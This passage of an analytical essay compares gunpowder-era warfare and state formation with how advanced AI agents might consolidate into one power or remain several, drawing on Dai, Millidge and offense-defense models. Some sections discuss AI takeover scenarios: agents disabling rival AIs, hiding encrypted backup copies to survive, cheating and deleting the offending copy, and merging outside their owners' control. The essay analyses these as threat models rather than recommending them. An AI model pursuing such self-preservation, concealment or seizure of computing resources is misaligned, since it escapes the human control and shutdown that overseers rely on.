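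A copied model still needs chips to run on. If two powers have the same model but one has fourteen times the computing capacity, that power can run about fourteen times as many AI agents or let each one work much longer. Distillation and open weights reduce differences in the quality of models, but not in how much each power can run them. No one knows how much the extra agents would add to a country's military power, or whether their value would level off.

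A lead also has to last long enough for its owner to use it. McNeill thought a single ruler might have dominated Europe by keeping the best gunmakers for a generation. A lead of several months in AI gives its owner much less time, which may be too little unless AI can greatly shorten the time needed to build weapons and win a war.

### Likenesses to artillery and castles

The largest data centres are the closest match to the artillery of 1450. Few governments or companies can afford one, and extra effort cannot make a small one do the same work. But the French king's guns were obviously useful against his neighbours' walls, whereas the military value of the largest models is still mostly inferred. Long-range drones resemble artillery in a different way. They are cheap to launch but expensive to stop, so they most strain countries that cannot afford air defence, much as the cost of cannon-proof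 walls strained Siena.

Short-range drones at the front serve some of the same purpose as a castle, because they let a smaller force delay a larger one at a fraction of the cost. But a castle could stand for generations with modest repairs, so it could still protect a lord who was short of money for a while. Ukraine uses up millions of drones a year and has to keep changing their design, which means a country that relies on drones needs steady funding.

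Software proofs and copied models have no good equivalent in the history of fortification or gunnery. A proof about a shared software library protects everyone who uses that version, including those who paid nothing for it, whereas new walls at Antwerp did not protect Siena. No medieval founder could have cast a bombard by studying where another king's shots landed, but distillation allows roughly that, because it trains a new model on an existing model's outputs.

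## Arguments from this history to advanced AI agents

If rivals can copy an AI model, its owner can too. This could remove an old limit on the size of states, which is that a ruler has to act through people who want other things. King John lost Rochester Castle in 1215 because its constable let the rebels in. An AI agent could leave a distant data centre to an exact copy of itself. Some writers therefore expect advanced agents to end up as one power. Others expect weaker agents to ally against any agent that comes close to dominating them, as European states often did.

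### The case for one power

In a keynote talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked why ancient Egypt never conquered the world. Revenue from conquered land pays for more troops, so an empire's growth ought to speed up. His answer is that a pharaoh cannot lead every army himself. The general he appoints may want to be pharaoh, and the officials he sends to collect taxes may keep the money. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general and stay in constant contact with it.

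Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, had made a more detailed argument in 2019. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suggested that separate AIs might merge by combining their *utility functions*, which give each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he then described a route that needs no merger. Copies of one AGI, all serving the same person, could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does today.

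Many industries have economies of scale, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies eventually stop growing. Dai thinks most of this cost comes from people wanting different things. For example, a monopolist loses worthwhile sales because customers will not reveal how much they would pay. Two copies of one AGI could ask each other what they would pay. In the earlier illustration of defence costs, the cheapest size for a polity was √(F/c), where c was the difficulty of control. If copying cut c to a ten-thousandth, the cheapest size would be a hundred times larger.

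*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts that some countries will see this advantage, nationalise their productive resources and put them all under one AGI. Countries that refused would fall behind. Dai recalls that Carl Shulman had reached a similar conclusion about computer emulations of human brains. A country that allowed large groups of emulations to work selflessly might grow so fast that other countries had to copy it or lose their power.

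Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Dai's argument compelling for AGIs that do what their overseers intend, but he raised two main doubts in a public exchange with him. The first was that loyal copies could still struggle to communicate. At the large companies where Shah had worked, the plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, and this was more of a problem than any disagreement with it. Dai replied that a huge organisation could run its divisions almost as separate companies and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests are a bigger problem than communication. Dai stayed somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

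Shah also doubted that competition between countries would force them to centralise. He expected laws against monopoly to survive, and asked what would make a less efficient country disappear. He accepted that direct military competition would push countries to centralise. The history supports this distinction. Poland's weak treasury was fatal because it had armed neighbours who wanted its land, while many poor and inefficient states have survived since 1945 because few neighbours have tried to conquer them. Dai replied that inefficient countries might survive but would have little influence over the long-run future. He also acknowledged that many Western intellectuals had once wrongly expected central planning to outperform markets.

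Easier communication is another possible reason to expect larger units. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does a job itself when that costs less than paying outsiders to do it. Telephones and computers reduced both costs, so they could have made firms either larger or smaller, but the biggest firms became much larger. AI agents may be able to share the contents of their memories directly, which is far faster than speech. Many agents could then become so closely connected that it would be hard to say whether they were a society or a single mind.

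States are a weaker precedent for Dai's argument than firms are. The average area of a state fell by half during the twentieth century, even though communication improved enormously. Britain could send orders to India far more easily in 1947 than in 1857, but too many Indians no longer wanted to obey them. Better communication helps a ruler coordinate people who already share his aims, but it also helps his opponents organise. Dai's argument therefore depends much more on shared aims than on fast communication.

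### Whether separate agents could merge

The simplest compromise between agents A and B is a successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions:

U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

Suppose that w, the weight on A's utility, is 0.6, and that each agent's utility grows with the logarithm of the resources devoted to its aims, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. The successor then gives 60 per cent of the resources to A's aims and 40 per cent to B's. If each agent values every extra unit equally, the successor gives everything to A. An agent that expected to get nothing would demand a guaranteed share, so agreeing on a weight may not be enough.

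Human negotiators often fail to reach a deal because one side could later break it, and AI agents could solve this problem by merging. Suppose a strong state would win a war against a weak one four times in five. Both would avoid the damage of fighting if they drew lots with the same odds instead. But if the strong state lost the draw, it could attack anyway, which would cut the weak state's overall chance of survival from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. If two AI agents merged into a successor that wanted what both had agreed on, the successor would have no reason to break the agreement.

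*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) disputes the starting point. It seems increasingly likely that AIs will not have explicit utility functions, and merging their utility functions may then be no more feasible than merging those of two people. Reading another AI's code might reveal about as much as a brain scan does. Two agents could perhaps train a successor to make choices they both approve of, without writing down a utility function. But each would still have to check that the other had not hidden something in the successor, and that the program it inspected was the one that would run.

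Human control is a further obstacle to merging. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its behaviour could hardly merge with one that does not, or with one that answers to different people. As long as companies and governments keep this control, two AIs can merge only if their owners agree, and the owners have the same reasons to distrust each other as any two governments do. Dai sees this as a danger, because AIs that cannot merge might lose out to those that can.

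### The case for many powers

Millidge thinks a world with many AIs could last, partly because most investments bring diminishing returns, and an AI's efforts to make itself smarter may too. He also points to the large gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody". An agent with a strength of 30 is three times as strong as any of seven rivals with 10 each, but the rivals together have 70. In conquest games, the leader's extra land supports extra soldiers, so the leader would eventually crush passive opponents, but human opponents often notice and join forces.

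He compares this to how natural selection preserves variety. When a species becomes very common, others gain more by exploiting its weaknesses, which is one reason a fairly uniform ocean contains many kinds of plankton. But he does not rule out a singleton. Once one exists, nothing would remain to break it up, so the chance of having reached one can only grow with time. The same was true of Kuperman's simulated states when chance decided every fight.

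A coalition also needs time to form. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a leading AI that wants to disable its rivals permanently and a second AI that starts later. One power results if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The leading AI almost certainly wins if the second AI is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. Its chance is about 0.3 per cent if the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, allowing for some uncertainty in each figure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the conditions for a single power are fairly likely.

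Developers' leads of several months would easily satisfy the inequality if an attack took days. But in the model, an attack permanently disables any rival without a prepared defence, and it is doubtful that such an attack exists. Breaking into one small test network, as OpenAI's models did for AISI, is much easier than disabling another company's AI along with its backups, its staff and the government that protects it.

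Naci Cankaya, in a LessWrong essay summarised in Pulse Augur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage*, argues that independent powers can coexist without anyone to police them if attacking isn't worth the risk. Cankaya's reason is that an intruder has to stay hidden throughout the attack, because the defender needs to notice it only once. This reverses the common claim that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, it has only a 12 per cent chance of staying secret. If exposure also means failure and punishment, the attack is worthwhile only when the prize is more than seven times as large as the punishment.

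One objection to this argument is that superintelligent AI would break its assumptions. Deterrence works only if the victims survive the attack, can punish the attacker and can watch the places where an attacker might prepare. A superintelligence might build factories underground or in space, develop weapons nobody else had imagined and keep backup copies of itself. If punishment cannot hurt the attacker, even near-certain exposure will not deter it. The objection is serious if one AI is far ahead of everyone else, but less convincing if several are equally capable, since the others could also build hidden backups and search for secret factories.

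Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) identify two other advantages for attackers in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. A hostile AI can break laws that AIs defending people have to obey. It might also need to win in only one field, such as biological weapons, even if defences work in every other field. The second advantage matters more for human survival than for the number of AI powers, because a disease that killed people would not directly harm rival AIs, though rivals that depended on human engineers would soon suffer.

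### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Most of these arguments assume that technology alone determines how easy it is to attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that it can also depend on how much both sides spend. In the paper's model of a ground invasion, the attacker chooses where to strike, while the defender has to guard every place. Suppose there are ten places, each with room for 10,000 attacking soldiers, and the attacker needs twice as many soldiers as the defender at a place to break through there.

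Suppose a defender spreads its army evenly over ten places, an attacker can fit at most 10,000 men into each place, and the attacker loses two men for every defender it meets. If both armies have 10,000 men, the attacker sends them all to one place, loses 2,000 men to the 1,000 defenders there, and gets 8,000 through. If both have 20,000, the attacker strikes in two places and gets 12,000 through. If both have 50,000, each place has 5,000 defenders, which is enough to stop 10,000 attackers, so nobody gets through. In this example, growth in both armies helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

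Their model of software flaws works in much the same way. Each side searches for flaws at random, the defender repairs those it finds, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number left for the attacker is:

A × (N − D) / N

The table uses a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left for the attacker |
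|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones. As the defender gets closer to finding every flaw, the attacker finds fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different AI tools might find the same flaws more often than different human experts do, which would help the defender sooner.

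The last row matters most for small powers. A defender that has repaired all 100 flaws is safe from this kind of attack however much the attacker spends. If it can afford to find only 20, a rich attacker can find all 100 and use the remaining 80. Full repair has a fixed price, as cannon-proof walls did, and a power that can pay it does not have to match its enemy's budget. Anthropic's software proofs suggest that this price is falling for some programs. However, the model leaves out new flaws, and AI writes new software very quickly.

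Defence does not always catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe think attack probably keeps gaining with missiles. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and interceptors work 80 per cent of the time, two missiles out of ten get through, and so do 200 out of 1,000. The defender could catch up only by filling the sky so densely with interceptors that nothing could pass, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. A defensive swarm of drones might manage this because drones can hover and coordinate their movements, but nobody knows whether it would.

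Some people doubt that technology changes the balance between attack and defense much. One argument, made in 2023, was that cyberattacks had neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet, even though computing power had become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Deaths in war per head of population also showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. The suggested reason was that every attacker also has something to defend. A conqueror has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep their own computers secure, so a technology that helps only with attack or only with defense may do little for anyone's overall power.

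Critics replied that castles, cannon and machine guns clearly did change the balance between attack and defence. Deaths are a poor measure of that balance, because easier attack can reduce fighting, as Tchaouchev argues it did after 1453. There may also be no single balance to measure. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance (Pt. 1)* argues that the cost of attack relative to defence depends on who is attacking whom, over what ground and for what purpose. Drones in Ukraine, for example, favour defence at the front and attack behind it.

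### Entry costs and decisiveness

In Europe, the high cost of guns and fortresses most hurt the polities that could not pay, but there were always several powers that could afford them. This helps explain why the number of states fell from hundreds to dozens, but not why it would fall to one. AI is expensive to train but cheap to copy. As *AGIs as collectives* points out, developers will have strong incentives to run many copies of a successful AGI, and the copies could work together so well that it makes sense to treat them as one agent.

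The number of agents can be a poor guide to the number of powers. A million copies with the same aims would be one power, but they could be many if they served different owners. An independent power would need secure access to chips, electricity and eventually the factories that make chips. An agent that runs on somebody else's computers depends on their owner, unlike a lord with his own castle. Because becoming a power is expensive, there would probably be few AI powers, though there would be more if openly released models stayed nearly as capable as the best ones.

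Whether a few competitors are reduced to one depends more on decisiveness, which is how strongly an advantage in resources affects who wins. In Hirshleifer's model, a lead shrinks when decisiveness is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Historians cannot measure decisiveness directly, but the European battle data suggest that money helped states win wars without guaranteeing victory. AI could make a lead grow faster, because a better AI might speed up the research that produces its successor.

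If one developer is three months ahead of another, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, or about ninety times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. Training new models and building data centres currently take months, so the two-week rate would be hard to sustain. Rivals can also narrow the gap by learning from the leader's outputs. Decisiveness therefore favours a single power only if AI improvement becomes extremely fast and the leader can keep its methods secret.

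### Distance and the cost of governing

Armies weakened as they marched, which protected many small states. Distance barely weakens an AI's attack on a computer network, because a signal can reach the other side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second. Seizing the building that houses the computers still takes soldiers or robots, which need transport and supplies. On Earth, distance would therefore protect AI powers less than it protected kingdoms, which favours consolidation.

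Over much longer distances this reverses. A message to the nearest star system takes more than four years, and Millidge thinks a mind spread that widely could not stay coherent. It would have to send a successor to act alone, and the successor might come to want different things. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* concludes that in a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each controlling a galaxy, attack would take far more matter and energy than defence. Both arguments make many powers more likely in the distant future, unless one agent wins on Earth first and can keep its distant successors loyal.

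Governing conquered territory was often harder than taking it, as European empires found in their colonies. An AI that captured a working data centre could erase the previous occupant and run its own copies there. The data centre would add to the AI's strength almost at once, and no conquered population would remain inside the machines to resist.

People would still maintain the power stations and make the chips, at least at first, and they could go on strike or sabotage them. A defender could also destroy its own chips before losing them, which would make conquest less profitable. Copies of an AI would also learn different things in different places, and some might begin to use resources for their own ends, a danger Millidge compares to cancer. If the copies keep the same aims, the falling cost of government is the best reason to expect AI powers to grow larger than states ever did.

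### Withdrawal and coalitions

In Desierto and Koyama's model, a castle let a baron withdraw part of his resources if the king cheated him. An AI agent could protect itself by hiding encrypted copies in many places, so an attacker could never be sure of having destroyed them all. But a hidden copy without computers to run on has little power, much like a deposed king living abroad, and large data centres are easy to see from space. An AI may therefore find it easier to survive than to stay independent.

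Hidden copies would make it harder to wipe out a rival, which favours a world with many agents rather than one. They would also make agreements harder to enforce. A government can usually find a person who breaks a contract, but an agent might cheat, delete the copy that did it and keep running other copies elsewhere. Other agents would want strong guarantees before trusting it, perhaps including control over some of the chips it uses.

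Qin broke up its enemies' alliances with bribes and false promises, while European alliances held more often. AI agents might keep their alliances together better than either did if they could check one another's intentions and commit themselves to fight. Free-riding would become difficult, and a false promise like Qin's offer of land to Chu would be easier to expose. But agents built from the same model could share a weakness, so a trick that worked on one ally might work on all of them.

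The ability to make firm commitments also helps a dominant agent hold its own parts together, and it can turn a defensive alliance into a merger. If one power has a strength of 40 and three others have 20 each, an alliance of the three can contain the largest and leave four independent powers. If the three merge, only two powers remain, with strengths of 60 and 40, and the merged power may be able to conquer the other. Coalitions therefore make conquest by the strongest agent less likely, but they keep power divided among several agents only if the allies stay separate.

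### Conquest and voluntary merging

Easy defence makes conquest unattractive, but its effect on voluntary merging is less obvious. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is very strong, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short, with relatively small losses. The states do worst between these extremes, because they need large armies to keep the peace and any war is a big one.

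Two AI powers would therefore save least by merging when defence is strong. If each has resources of 50, a merger saves 4 when each has to spend only 2 on guarding against the other, and 30 when each has to spend 15. Agents with very different aims would probably not give up their independence to save 4, especially if an arms agreement could save part of that.

But strong defence also makes a merger safer to begin. The two agents could each hand over their 50 units of resources to a joint successor in ten equal stages. If one cheats after the first stage, the other loses 5 units and can still protect the remaining 45. Where attack is easy, the cheater could use what it had gained to seize the rest. A cautious agent might therefore refuse to start, even though a merger would save it more than it would where defence is strong.

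The ease of attack would also affect the terms of a merger. If two agents bargain according to what each could expect from a war, one with half the other's strength gets a third of the weight in their joint utility function when decisiveness is 1, but only a ninth when it is 3. An agent that accepts a ninth because the alternative is destruction has not merged voluntarily in any useful sense, just as a town that surrendered when the king's guns arrived had not chosen to join France. Counting the agents that remain would not distinguish a forced merger from a voluntary one.

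The ability to withdraw makes a merger safe to start, but once the merger is complete, no separate agent is left to withdraw. From then on, each side's interests depend entirely on whether the successor has the aims they agreed on. Agents that doubted this would prefer a union they could leave. They might share computers and a common defence while each kept enough of its own chips to survive alone, and they would still count as several powers. Bavaria joined the German Empire on roughly these terms in 1871.
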